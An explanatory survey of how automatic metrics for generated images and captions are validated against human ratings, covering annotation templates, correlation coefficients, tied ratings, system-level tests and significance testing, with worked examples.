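In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much the form of the answer matters. They wrote or collected 2,000 prompts, generated images for them with four models (Imagen, Muse, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5), and asked people to judge the images using four templates. Forty raters spent 2,675 hours giving about 108,000 answers.

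Half of the prompts came from existing datasets. The other half were new and covered twelve skills, such as counting, colour and rendering text. The ranges below show the lowest and highest alpha across the four models, or across the six model pairs for the side-by-side template.

| Template | What the rater does | Alpha, existing prompts | Alpha, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | Rates from 1 to 5 how consistent the image is with the prompt | 0.36–0.78 | 0.56–0.59 |
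| Word by word | Marks each word of the prompt as aligned, not aligned or unsure | 0.66–0.82 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Question by question | Answers a list of generated questions about the image | 0.57–0.72 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Side by side | Picks the better match from two models' images | 0.39–0.54 | 0.49–0.60 |

One image for the prompt "The raccoon holds the cat" shows why the Likert scale does worse than the detailed templates on the new prompts. Its three raters gave it a 2, a 3 and a 4. They all saw that something was wrong but deducted different amounts. The detailed templates give raters less room to differ in this way, and they average many small answers, which reduces the effect of any single mistake.

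High agreement doesn't guarantee that the question was good. The generated questions come from DSG, which handles negation poorly. For "A church without a steeple", raters can easily agree that there is no steeple, but that answer counts against a correct image.

The choice of annotation template could reverse the ranking of two models on the same images. On the existing prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat Imagen in the word-by-word ratings (0.86 to 0.74) and on the Likert scale (0.67 to 0.60), but Imagen won in the question-by-question ratings (0.84 to 0.76) and in side-by-side comparisons. All four differences were statistically significant.

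The ranking also depended on the prompts. SDXL had the highest average on the existing prompts with all three rating templates, although its lead over Muse was mostly too small to be significant. On the new prompts, Muse came first with all three templates, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had done well in the word-by-word ratings, came last.

Wiles and colleagues then selected "reliable" prompts, keeping only those where the raters' disagreement stayed below half of the maximum for every model and every rating template. This left 531 existing and 725 new prompts. Average alpha on the side-by-side template, which was not used in the selection, rose from 0.45 to 0.47 for the existing prompts and from 0.55 to 0.62 for the new ones. (These averages come from the paper's detailed results; its main text gives 0.49 and 0.54 for the new prompts.) After the selection, the templates no longer gave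 conflicting results about the models on the new prompts, and gave fewer on the existing ones.

However, this filter favours easy prompts. Among the new prompts, those with the highest agreement, such as "five cats" and "a green boat", averaged about 21 characters. Those with the most disagreement averaged 82 characters and included scenes with many objects, vague ideas such as "a futuristic sculpture", and things that a rater may never have seen, such as a bottle of Irn-Bru. A correlation on reliable prompts is weak evidence of how a metric would do on the rest.

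A better template can make some of the difficult prompts easier to judge. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, gave the same six annotators different templates for the same images. When a prompt named a landmark, an artistic style or a particular character or product, the annotators answered "unsure" 63% of the time. That fell to 2.5% when they saw three pictures of the real thing beside the generated image. Alpha rose from 0.47 to 0.57, and to 0.64 when the annotators could give a graded answer, although with 30 prompts the uncertainty ranges overlap.

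When annotators judged written words in an image, their agreement (alpha) was 0.63 with a yes/no question, 0.81 with a graded scale and 0.89 with word-by-word marking. A yes/no question doesn't distinguish one wrong letter from gibberish, so annotators have to decide for themselves how strict to be.

### Three tasks for the same metric

Wiles and colleagues also tested metrics, and they separated three tasks that a single correlation can fail to distinguish: scoring single images, choosing the better of two images for the same prompt, and ranking whole models. The table gives the Spearman correlation with Likert ratings for the first task and the share of correct choices for the second. Their own metric, Gecko, uses questions about the image, as TIFA does, but makes sure that they cover the whole prompt and drops any unrelated to it.

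| Metric | Single images, existing prompts | Choice of two, existing prompts | Single images, new prompts | Choice of two, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.16 | 54.4% | 0.18 | 67.2% |
| PyramidCLIP | 0.27 | 64.3% | 0.25 | 70.7% |
| TIFA | 0.34 | 41.7% | 0.32 | 53.2% |
| DSG | 0.47 | 49.6% | 0.45 | 58.1% |
| VQAScore, with Gemini Flash | 0.54 | 73.1% | 0.57 | 76.5% |
| Gecko metric, with Gemini Flash | 0.58 | 72.2% | 0.59 | 78.8% |

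DSG is far better than CLIP at scoring single images but clearly worse at choosing between two, probably in part because it often gives both the same score. VQAScore and the Gecko metric do well at both tasks, though they also used a newer model than TIFA and DSG did.

People's ratings predict their side-by-side choices imperfectly. On the reliable prompts, ratings from each of the three templates favoured the image that raters preferred side by side in only about 71% of cases. The Gecko metric's scores did so in 74% of cases on the existing prompts and 80% on the new ones. This is weak evidence that the metric assesses images better than people do, because averages of three ratings on a coarse scale probably tie more often than the metric's scores.

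In the third task, people found a significant difference between five of the six pairs of models on the reliable prompts. CLIP got two of the five backwards, ranking Stable Diffusion 1.5 above Imagen and SDXL above Muse. TIFA and DSG each missed one difference but reversed none, though both had been worse than CLIP at choosing between two images. The Gecko metric found all five. Four image models are a small sample, so adding a fifth could change these results.

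Wiles and colleagues use an invented example to explain how a metric can give the better image a higher score on every prompt and still rank models badly. Model A is much better than model B on one prompt and very slightly worse on two others, so A is better overall. The metric gives A's images 0.1 each and B's images 0.05, 0.8 and 0.8, so A averages 0.1 and B averages 0.55. Averaging produces the wrong winner because the metric's scores are comparable within a prompt but not between prompts.

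Conversely, a metric that scores model A's images 0.8, 0.7 and 0.72 and model B's 0.1, 0.69 and 0.71 ranks the models correctly but chooses the wrong image on two of the three prompts. Wiles and colleagues recommend that researchers who can't afford all four templates test a metric on at least one template that rates single images and one that compares two.

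## Computing the agreement between scores and people

Researchers can use several coefficients to compare a metric's scores with human ratings, and these often give conflicting results. They also have to decide how to treat tied ratings, whether to average the ratings across raters first, and whether to compare single images or whole models. These choices can change the result by more than the gap between two competing metrics.

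### Five captions, six coefficients

Suppose people rated five captions from 1 to 4, and a metric scored the same captions. The numbers are invented.

| Caption | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.55 |
| B | 1 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 0.58 |
| D | 3 | 0.70 |
| E | 4 | 0.66 |

For Kendall's tau, the five captions form ten pairs. Seven are concordant, meaning the metric and the people ordered the two captions the same way. Two are discordant because the metric scores B above C and D above E, while people rated them the other way round. The last pair, A and B, is tied because both captions got a 1.

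All three versions of tau start from the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant ones, here 7 − 2 = 5. They differ in the divisor. Tau-a divides by the number of all pairs:

tau-a = 5 / 10 = 0.50.

Tau-b takes the number of untied pairs in each list (nine for the people, ten for the metric) and divides by the square root of their product:

tau-b = 5 / √(9 × 10) = 0.53.

Tau-c uses the number of captions, n, and the number of distinct values, k, in whichever list has fewer of them. Here n is 5 and k is 4:

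tau-c = 2 × 5 / (n² × (k − 1) / k) = 10 / (25 × 0.75) = 0.53.

Ties keep tau-a from reaching 1. Tau-b and tau-c correct for this, but only partly when one list has ties and the other doesn't. A metric that ordered all nine untied pairs correctly would get 0.90 on tau-a, 0.95 on tau-b and 0.96 on tau-c.

For Pearson's r, the measure of straight-line relation, take the distance of each caption's rating from the average rating and the distance of its score from the average score, and multiply the two. The products add up to 0.252. Then divide by the square root of the two sums of squared distances, multiplied together:

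r = 0.252 / √(6.8 × 0.01488) = 0.79.

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks. The human ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4 and 5, since tied captions share the average of their places, and the metric's ranks are 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4. This gives a rho of 0.72. Pairwise accuracy is the share of untied pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do, here 7 of 9, or 78%.

| Coefficient | Value | High when | Suits |
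|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.50 | Most of all pairs are in the right order | Ratings without ties |
| Tau-b | 0.53 | The same, with a correction for ties in either list | Two lists with similar numbers of levels |
| Tau-c | 0.53 | The same, with a correction for the number of levels | A few rating levels against a continuous score |
| Spearman's rho | 0.72 | No candidate is far from its proper rank | Overall order, where large misplacements matter most |
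| Pearson's r | 0.79 | Scores rise in proportion to ratings | Uses where the size of a difference matters |
| Pairwise accuracy | 78% | The better of two candidates gets the higher score | Choosing between candidates |

The same metric on the same captions can get anything from 0.50 to 0.79 depending on the statistic, so a rho of 0.6 in one paper doesn't show better agreement than a tau of 0.5 in another. Accuracy is the easiest statistic to interpret. When there are no ties, it equals (1 + tau) / 2, so a tau of 0.50 means that 75% of pairs are in the right order.

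### When two coefficients disagree

Pearson's r can be high even when a metric orders most candidates badly. Suppose five images have average ratings of 1.0, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9, and a metric scores them 0.10, 0.33, 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30. Both lists put the first image far below the rest, but the metric reverses the order of the other four. Pearson's r is still 0.98 because of the first image, while Spearman's rho is 0 and Kendall's tau is −0.2.

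Something like this may have happened to CLIPScore on the generated images of RichHF-18K. Ramos and colleagues list it with an r of 0.302 and a rho of 0.057, both taken from earlier publications. The rho is so low that CLIPScore's ranking of the images barely matches the human one. ImageReward, a metric trained on human preferences, has a similar r of 0.329 but a much higher rho of 0.275. On the other two sets in the same comparison, GenAI-Bench and TIFA160, CLIPScore's two coefficients differ by less than 0.04.

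A group of badly mismatched images to which CLIPScore gives low scores would explain the gap between r and rho, but the way r was calculated might also explain it. Ramos and colleagues compute rho on the raw scores and follow an earlier paper's procedure for r. In research on image quality, such procedures often fit a curve to the scores first, which usually raises r. In either case, rho is the more relevant measure for someone who wants to pick the better of two images.

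*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of machine translation metrics, recommends reporting both Pearson and Kendall correlations when order and proportion both matter. Translation researchers have worked on these questions for longer than image researchers and have done most of the careful work on ties.

### Tied ratings

Ties are common in human ratings because most scales have only four or five levels. Metrics vary much more in how often they produce ties. Cosine similarity almost never gives two captions the same score, while a judge that outputs whole numbers does so very often.

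Ties in a metric's own scores can raise its correlation. Rounded to one decimal, the five scores in the first example become 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. Both discordant pairs are now ties, so no pair is in the wrong order. Tau-b rises from 0.53 to 0.82 and tau-c from 0.53 to 0.96, although the rounded metric no longer distinguishes D from E or C from A.

Deutsch and colleagues found a more serious version of this in real data. Translation researchers often compute tau separately for each source sentence, across its translations, and average the results. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, tau is undefined and the sentence is left out of the average. When Deutsch and colleagues grouped a leading metric's scores into a few coarse steps, its average tau-b rose greatly because hard sentences were left out. The same could happen with generated images. *TIT-Score*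 (2025), for example, reports rank correlations over the 13 images for each prompt.

Counting every metric tie as an error, as the yearly translation competition did for many years, is too harsh on metrics that often produce ties. In Deutsch and colleagues' comparison, a metric based on GPT-4 ranked 15th of 18 under that rule but first under tau-b. Breaking ties at random would have raised the correlation of a weaker version, based on GPT-3.5, from −0.34 to about 0.15.

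Their own proposal is a pairwise accuracy that also gives credit for ties that the metric and the people have in common:

accuracy with ties = (concordant pairs + pairs tied in both lists) / all pairs.

In the paper's example, people scored six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and gets six pairs wrong because it gives different scores to translations that people scored equally. Tau-b is nearly the same for both metrics (0.78 and 0.77), and tau-c is higher for the worse one (0.58 and 0.75). The paper prints half these tau-c values because its formula lacks the factor of 2. Accuracy with ties is 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second.

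Continuous metrics would do badly on this measure because they never produce a tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied when they differ by less than a threshold. A program tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. In the five-caption example, tie calibration doesn't raise the accuracy above 70%. A threshold just above 0.05 correctly ties A and B, but it also ties A and C, which were in the right order before.

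The result needs a different baseline from ordinary accuracy. In Deutsch and colleagues' English–German data, 53% of the pairs were tied, mostly because both translations had no errors. A metric that gives every translation the same score therefore reached 53.4%, and the best real metric reached 60.5%.

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) showed in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that calibration also favours continuous metrics. They added a tiny amount of random noise to the scores of a discrete metric. The noise cannot improve the metric, since it leaves different scores in the same order and only breaks ties at random. Yet when few human scores were tied, the noisy copy did much better than the original. Calibration could remove the copy's ties by setting its threshold close to zero, but it couldn't remove the ties already in the original's scores. Choosing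 the threshold on separate data didn't solve the problem, because the share of ties varies between datasets.

Another objection is that accuracy gives a trivial difference in quality the same weight as a huge one. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, instead compute Pearson's r on the differences between translations of the same sentence. They tested both measures with a decoy metric that scores a translation without access to the original text. The decoy ranked 6th of 26 by calibrated accuracy and 16th by the new measure. But a single extreme score can distort the new measure, as with any use of r.

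It is doubtful whether image researchers should give credit for ties. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, point out that the argument for doing so depends on fine-grained error counts by experts. On a five-point scale, two captions may both get a 3 even though one is slightly better. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) nevertheless applies accuracy with tie calibration to ratings of this kind.

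Work on generated images mostly avoids the problem of ties. *TIT-Score* leaves out human ties and reports accuracy on the remaining 12,832 pairs. If people compared every two images for the same prompt, that excludes about 18% of the pairs. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) counts two aesthetic scores as tied if they differ by less than 3.5 on a 100-point scale. For coarse ratings, a reasonable compromise is to leave out human ties, give half credit when only the metric has a tie, and report how many pairs of each kind there were.

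### How CLIPScore passed its first test

The 2021 validation of CLIPScore became a model for validating later metrics. Hessel and colleagues compared CLIPScore with reference-based metrics on four sets of human judgements of plain descriptions.

| Test set | Measure | CLIPScore | Best rival | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k-Expert | Tau-c, in points | 51.2 | 50.1 (ViLBERTScore-F) | 43.9 |
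| Flickr8k-CF | Tau-b, in points | 34.4 | 29.5 (LEIC) | 24.6 |
| Composite | Tau-c, in points | 53.8 | 52.4 (ViLBERTScore-F) | 37.7 |
| Pascal-50S | Pairwise accuracy | 80.7% | 80.7% (TIGEr) | 79.6% |

On the first and third sets, CLIPScore has a small lead over the strongest competing metrics, which used both the image and the references. Hessel and colleagues give no uncertainty range for this lead, and a paired test would be needed to tell whether it is real. CLIPScore's lead over CIDEr, which most captioning papers reported at the time, is 7 points on Flickr8k-Expert and 16 on Composite. For literal descriptions of everyday photographs, these results were good evidence that researchers could drop references without losing agreement with people.

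With four rating levels and thousands of captions, tau-c is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant pairs, divided by 0.75. CLIPScore's tau-c of 51.2 points on Flickr8k-Expert therefore doesn't mean that it ordered about half the pairs correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that 58% of the ratings in Flickr8k-Expert are the lowest possible, so at least 40% of all pairs are tied. Even a metric that ordered every untied pair correctly could get at most about 80 points (0.60 / 0.75). By the same arithmetic, CLIPScore must have ordered more than 80% of the untied pairs correctly, though many of those pairs include a caption that plainly doesn't belong to the picture.

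The Pascal-50S result also combines easy and hard cases. CLIPScore chose correctly in 99.3% of cases when one of two human captions was wrong for the image, 96.4% when one caption was human and the other machine-generated, 70.4% when both were machine-generated, and 56.5% when both were correct human captions. The 80.7% is the plain average of these four figures. For comparing two captioning models, the relevant figure is the 70.4%.

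### How reporting choices move the result

Hessel and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier results, and their appendix shows how much the measured agreement depends on details that papers rarely discuss. Most earlier papers had treated the three ratings of each Flickr8k-Expert caption as separate items, so each caption appeared three times with the same metric score. Averaging the three ratings first raises the agreement for SPICE, an older metric, from 44.9 points to 52.9.

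Averaging each caption's ratings before computing tau can raise the result. Suppose one caption has the ratings 1, 2 and 3, another has 2, 3 and 4, and the metric scores the second one higher. After averaging, there is one pair (2 against 3), which the metric orders correctly, so tau is 1. Without averaging, the six ratings form 15 pairs. Nine of them compare the two captions: six are concordant, one is discordant and two are tied. The other six compare different ratings of the same caption, which no metric could order because it gives each caption a single score. Tau-a is then (6 − 1) / 15 = 0.33.

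Hessel and colleagues say averaging may be more defensible, but they kept the separate ratings to make their results comparable with earlier ones. Averaging seems better for measuring how well a metric tracks general opinion. The eight-point difference between the two methods is seven times CLIPScore's lead over its best rival on this set.

The newer collections have the same problem, though it is harder to see. Zhang and colleagues note that the Spica test set contains the individual ratings that were averaged for the Nebula test set, along with some further captions. A metric's results on the two sets are therefore neither directly comparable nor independent evidence.

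On Composite, the choice of references affects the results far more than the version of tau. CIDEr gets 35 points with tau-b and 38 with tau-c. But if the reference that people rated for each photograph stays in the list of references, a reference-based metric compares that caption with itself. SPICE then gets 53 points instead of 40, and BLEU-1 gets 49 instead of 31. CLIPScore stays at 53.8 because it uses no references. Someone who took SPICE's result from a paper that kept the rated references in the list would conclude that SPICE and CLIPScore are about equally good.

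CLIPScore's first results on Pascal-50S were wrong for a similar reason. The dataset comes with two files of human judgements, one with 11 per pair and one with 48. Hessel and colleagues used the smaller file, which is not the standard one, and CLIPScore reached 83.7%, more than five points above every purely reference-based metric. After another researcher reported a discrepancy in March 2022, Hessel and colleagues switched to the larger file, and the lead shrank to less than a point. On pairs of correct human captions, CLIPScore had beaten CIDEr by 60.3% to 53.7%, but CIDEr scored higher with the 48 judgements.

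### From single images to whole models

So far the comparisons have been at instance level, between single image-text pairs. At system level, researchers average the scores for each captioning model's or image generator's outputs and check whether the metric ranks the models as people do. Agreement is usually much higher at system level than at instance level.

In *WeGenBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the same metrics with human judgments on single image pairs and on rankings of generators. For each of 2,000 prompts, they picked two images from different generators and asked experts which one fitted the prompt better. Their best metric is a vision-language judge, fine-tuned on expert reviews, that reasons step by step and deducts points for errors. Its AUC on single pairs was 0.75 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When they ranked 16 generators by average score, the judge's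 rho with the human ranking was 0.91. VQAScore had an AUC of 0.70 and a rho of 0.87.

If anything, the AUC overstates agreement, because it leaves out every pair that either the experts or the metric scored as a tie. A judge with a ten-point scale can give tied scores to some of the closest pairs, which excludes them from its test, so each metric is tested on a different set of pairs.

System-level agreement is higher because averaging reduces random error. Suppose that every image by generator A should score 0.1 higher than the matching image by generator B, and that the metric's random error on an image has a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2 = 0.28, nearly three times the true gap, so the metric scores A's image higher in only about 64% of pairs. With 4,000 images from 16 generators, each generator has about 250. Averaging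 over 250 images reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.28 / √250 = 0.018, less than a fifth of the gap, so the metric is almost certain to rank A first.

Averaging does not remove errors that always go in the same direction. If the metric also adds 0.15 to all of B's images because they look glossy, it scores B's image higher in 57% of pairs, and after averaging it ranks B first almost every time.

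Liang and colleagues' results for visual appeal fit this pattern. HPSv3, a metric trained on human preferences, had a pair-level AUC of 0.60. Their own metric, which compares each image with hand-picked examples of known quality, had 0.63. At the level of whole generators, HPSv3 had a rho of 0.24 and their metric had 0.83. Liang and colleagues argue that older metrics trained on human preferences give high scores to vivid colours and miss deformed limbs and faces, which could consistently favour some generators over others.

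A high system-level correlation is therefore useful for choosing a generator. But it gives little information about how well the metric would pick the best of several images for one prompt, because individual image scores still contain all of their random error.

### Why twelve systems are too few

System-level tests use thousands of images but have only one data point per model. Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on the 12 captioning models available from a 2015 competition. Its scores correlated with the share of captions that people found at least as good as a human one (rho = 0.59) and with the share that passed for human-written (rho = 0.63).

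The data have other weaknesses. Two of the 12 models produced identical captions, so there may be only 11 distinct models. People judged captions for one set of images, while the metrics scored captions for another, and some teams probably used different models for the two sets.

The small number would be a problem even with perfect data. If a metric has nothing to do with quality, its rho over n systems varies around zero with a standard deviation of

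1 / √(n − 1) = 1 / √11 = 0.30.

Now suppose that researchers try ten such worthless metrics and publish the best. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected result is

1.54 × 0.30 = 0.46.

Hessel and colleagues describe a simulation of this situation that takes the best of ten runs with random scores, and they report an average correlation of 0.91. That figure can't be right for the procedure they describe, because it is three standard deviations above zero and a random metric would reach it only about once in tens of thousands of tries. The average should be about 0.46, but their warning is still sound because that is not far below CLIPScore's 0.59.

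The estimate of 0.59 is just as uncertain. With 12 systems, the usual approximation for correlations gives a 95% range of about 0.02 to 0.87, which covers everything from a nearly useless metric to an excellent one. The 16 generators in *WeGenBench* help only a little. The same approximation gives 0.75 to 0.97 for the judge's rho of 0.91 and 0.66 to 0.95 for VQAScore's 0.87. More prompts would make each generator's average steadier, but the correlation would still be based on only 16 generators.

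Gao and colleagues found the same weakness in text generation. They compared 12 ways of computing agreement, combining Pearson, Spearman and Kendall with four ways of grouping the scores, on 32 metrics and 30 sets of human ratings. Both the coefficient and the grouping affected how the metrics ranked, but the grouping mattered more. System-level measures were the worst at telling metrics apart, and their rankings changed most when they split the data in half. Pearson's r over all texts at once was the best at telling metrics apart and gave the most stable rankings, although pooling different inputs can raise a metric's correlation if its scores track how easy the inputs are.

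Ordinary pairwise accuracy compares systems two at a time and treats a near-draw like a clear win, so with a dozen systems a few near-draws can decide which metric looks best. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) offers translation researchers a partial remedy called soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how statistically certain each difference is, in both the human ratings and the metric's scores. The soft version was more stable when the researchers removed systems or ratings, and it yielded more statistically significant differences between metrics. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025), a later study of translation metrics, works only at system level, partly because averages are almost never tied, so the disputed tie calibration is unnecessary.

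## What the coefficient measures and whether two metrics differ

Caption researchers usually validate a metric with Kendall's tau over thousands of rated captions. A metric can get a high tau by detecting plainly wrong captions, by ranking acceptable ones by quality, or both. Zhang and colleagues separated these two abilities in their 2026 audit of six sets of human ratings. They also tested which differences between metrics are larger than chance would explain, and found that large parts of the newer test sets, including the ratings, also occur in training data.

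### Detection and ranking

The Polaris test set has 26,122 samples, each one person's rating of one caption on a five-level scale. The lowest rating accounts for 23.7% of them. Tau compares samples in pairs. Two samples with the lowest rating are tied and add nothing. A pair with one lowest-rated sample tests detection, and a pair with none tests ranking unless the two ratings are tied.

The AUC measures detection. Here it is the probability that a metric gives a random higher-rated sample a better score than a random lowest-rated one. With L lowest-rated samples and H higher-rated ones, there are L × H detection pairs. The metric gets a share AUC of them right and the rest wrong, so its concordant pairs minus its discordant pairs come to

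L × H × (2 × AUC − 1).

Zhang and colleagues add the same difference for the ranking pairs and divide by the usual divisor of tau-c. The result is an exact split:

tau-c = detection weight × (2 × AUC − 1) + ranking weight × tau above the lowest rating.

The last term is tau-c computed on the higher-rated samples alone. Both weights depend only on the mix of ratings in the test set. If p is the share of lowest ratings and k the number of rating levels, then for Polaris

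detection weight = 2 × p × (1 − p) × k / (k − 1) = 2 × 0.237 × 0.763 × 5/4 = 0.452

ranking weight = (1 − p)² × k / (k − 1) × (k − 2) / (k − 1) = 0.763² × 5/4 × 3/4 = 0.546.

Suppose a metric has an AUC of 0.96, which is typical on Polaris, and a tau of 0.30 above the lowest rating, a figure chosen for illustration. Then

tau-c = 0.452 × 0.92 + 0.546 × 0.30 = 0.416 + 0.164 = 0.58.

Detection accounts for 72% of this total. A metric that identified every lowest-rated caption and scored the rest at random would still get 45 points.

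The next table gives the actual figures for all six sets. The two ranges on the right leave out word-overlap metrics such as BLEU.

| Test set | Lowest ratings | Tau of the top metric | Share from detection | AUC, all metrics | Tau above the lowest rating, all metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 24% | 60.5 | 70% | 0.96–0.97 | 20–33 |
| Spica | 26% | 63.1 | 73% | 0.96–0.98 | 17–34 |
| Nebula | 26% | 55.9 | 68% | 0.98 | 17–33 |
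| Flickr8k-Expert | 58% | 59.9 | 86% | 0.84–0.89 | 42–53 |
| Composite | 28% | 66.3 | 61% | 0.82–0.91 | 43–53 |
| Flickr8k-CF | 88% | 40.4 | 97% | 0.87–0.93 | 33–50 |

On Polaris, the gap between the worst and the best AUC accounts for about one point of overall tau. The same metrics differ by 13 points in ranking acceptable captions, which becomes 7 points of overall tau after weighting. A paper that reports only the overall tau therefore understates how much metrics differ in ranking these captions. On the three older sets, detection is harder, and metrics still differ in how well they do it.

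Bad captions are so easy to detect on the newer sets because most of them are obvious mismatches. On Polaris, for example, many captions have only one rating, and it is nearly always the lowest. Zhang and colleagues compared each candidate with its closest reference, using only CLIP's text encoder and no images. On Polaris and Spica, this reached an AUC of 0.98 at identifying captions whose only rating was the lowest.

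Other results fit the same pattern. In *EXPERT* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues tested their judge of the same name on caption pairs from Pascal-50S. It chose correctly 99.8% of the time when one of two human captions belonged to another image, but only 78.4% when both captions were machine-written. GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored 99.7% and 73.7%. In tests by Berger and colleagues, even BLEU-4, a word-overlap metric, reached 92.3% on the mismatched captions, but only 57.3% on the machine-written pairs. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) cites an earlier conclusion that metrics could tell terrible sentences from excellent ones but not medium from good.

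*BEiTScore* encountered the imbalance while testing whether BEiTScore++, a November 2026 version that adds an uncertainty range to each score, becomes less certain when an image is blurred. If a caption is already wrong, blur might only make the metric more certain of its low score, so the paper first dropped many of the captions that people had rated zero, leaving 3,624 Polaris samples.

### How CLIPScore can beat BLEU-1 and lose to it

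On all three recent test sets, CLIPScore beats BLEU-1 over all samples but loses to it when samples with the lowest rating are excluded. The split shows how both can be true. The AUCs and ranking taus below are invented, but the totals are close to the real Polaris values of 52.3 points for CLIPScore (Wada and colleagues) and 45.3 for BLEU-1 (Zhang and colleagues).

| | AUC | Tau above the lowest rating | Detection part | Ranking part | Total |
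|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like CLIPScore | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.416 | 0.109 | 0.525 |
| Like BLEU-1 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.325 | 0.131 | 0.456 |

Zhang and colleagues think the references help BLEU-1 here. BLEU-1 can pick up small differences in quality by comparing a caption's words with those in the references, whereas CLIP was trained to tell matching texts from non-matching ones and has little basis for ranking captions that all match. When CLIPScore uses references too, it closes most or all of the gap. The rating procedure may also have contributed to the gap, because Matsuda and colleagues asked people to judge each Nebula caption against the image and the references together, which favours any metric that uses the references.

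The reversal doesn't happen on Flickr8k-Expert or Composite. For captions above the lowest rating there, BLEU-1 gets 28 and 29 points, and CLIPScore gets at least 42. So CLIPScore is worse than BLEU-1 at ordering decent captions on the newer sets, whose captions come from more modern models, but not in general.

### Testing whether a lead is more than luck

Papers that introduce a metric often base their claims on small leads. Wada and colleagues called Polos state of the art because it led the next metric by 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 1.8 points on four test sets. Hirano and colleagues described Pearl's gains as substantial, with leads of 0.2 to 1.3 points in tau-c. They trained Pearl once, as was usual. When Zhang and colleagues retrained it, its score on Flickr8k-Expert moved by up to 5 points between epochs (passes over the training data) of a single run.

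Kilickaya, Erdem and colleagues (2016) argued in *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* that a list of correlations doesn't show whether two metrics really differ. They used the Williams test, which compares two metrics' correlations with the same human ratings and accounts for the correlation between the metrics.

Zhang and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how much tau would change with different images. They drew images at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until they had as many as the original set, so some images appeared more than once and others not at all. They computed tau on this new set and repeated the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the uncertainty range. They drew whole images, with all their captions and ratings, because eight ratings of the same caption are not independent evidence.

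A paired test takes the difference between two metrics within each draw and checks whether the range of those differences excludes zero. Comparing the metrics' separate ranges would lose information. Suppose that three draws give metric A 58, 60 and 62 points, and metric B 57, 59 and 61. An easy draw raises both scores, so the ranges overlap almost completely even though A is one point ahead in every draw.

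The last step is to correct for the number of comparisons. The audit ranks 31 metrics on Polaris, so there are 465 pairs to compare. Even if all the metrics were equally good, a test with a 5% error rate would produce about 23 false differences. Holm's procedure keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then requires the first to be below 0.05 / 465, or about 0.0001, the second below 0.05 / 464, and so on until one fails.

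### Which differences the test sets can show

The eight best metrics on a test set form 28 pairs. The table gives the number of pairs that Zhang and colleagues could tell apart after the correction. For the third column, they compared only captions of the same image and counted how often a metric gives the higher score to the caption people prefer. The last column counts the first-ranked metric and those they couldn't distinguish from it on overall tau.

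| Test set | All samples | Above the lowest rating | Two captions of one image | Metrics in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 12 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Spica | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Nebula | 1 | 1 | – | 7 |
| Flickr8k-Expert | 15 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Composite | 20 | 15 | – | 2 |
| Flickr8k-CF | 12 | 16 | – | 3 |

Nebula is nearly useless for choosing among good metrics. Flickr8k-Expert looks much better, mainly because it tests whether metrics can detect captions with the lowest rating. Among captions rated above that, it separates only 2 of the 28 pairs of metrics.

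The zeros for Polaris and Spica matter to anyone who wants to pick the better of two captions for an image. The Polaris test set has 26,122 ratings but only 539 pairs of captions that belong to the same image and have different human scores. If a metric gets 70% of those 539 choices right, the margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points. Flickr8k-Expert has 14,605 such pairs, and its margin is well under one point.

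Polos, DENEB and Pearl were released in that order, each presented as an improvement on earlier metrics. On Polaris, Spica and Nebula, their order changes from set to set, and only one of the nine pairwise differences is significant. That one favours Polos, the oldest. On the three older sets, eight of the nine differences are significant, and Pearl always ranks first, DENEB second and Polos third. The evidence for progress therefore comes from Flickr8k and Composite rather than from the larger collections that the same researchers built.

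### Can a metric agree with people better than people do?

A tau of 33 points above the lowest rating is less poor than it looks when compared with how well people would do. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues predicted each rating from the average of the other ratings of the same caption, then computed tau between the predictions and the ratings, as they would for a metric. This human reference is 31.1 points on Polaris, 30.2 on Spica and 52.5 on Flickr8k-Expert.

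Most metrics do significantly worse than that on the two newer sets (22 of 31 on Polaris and 19 of 30 on Spica). Three do significantly better on both. These are judges that also take the reference captions as input, and none was fitted to human ratings. The best of them is ahead by 2.4 points on Polaris and 3.7 on Spica.

The human prediction comes from a handful of ratings, quirks included, so a judge whose scores stay close to typical opinion can predict the next rating better. Such a result doesn't show that the judge is better than people at recognizing a good caption. The human reference is useful for orientation, but a metric can score above it.

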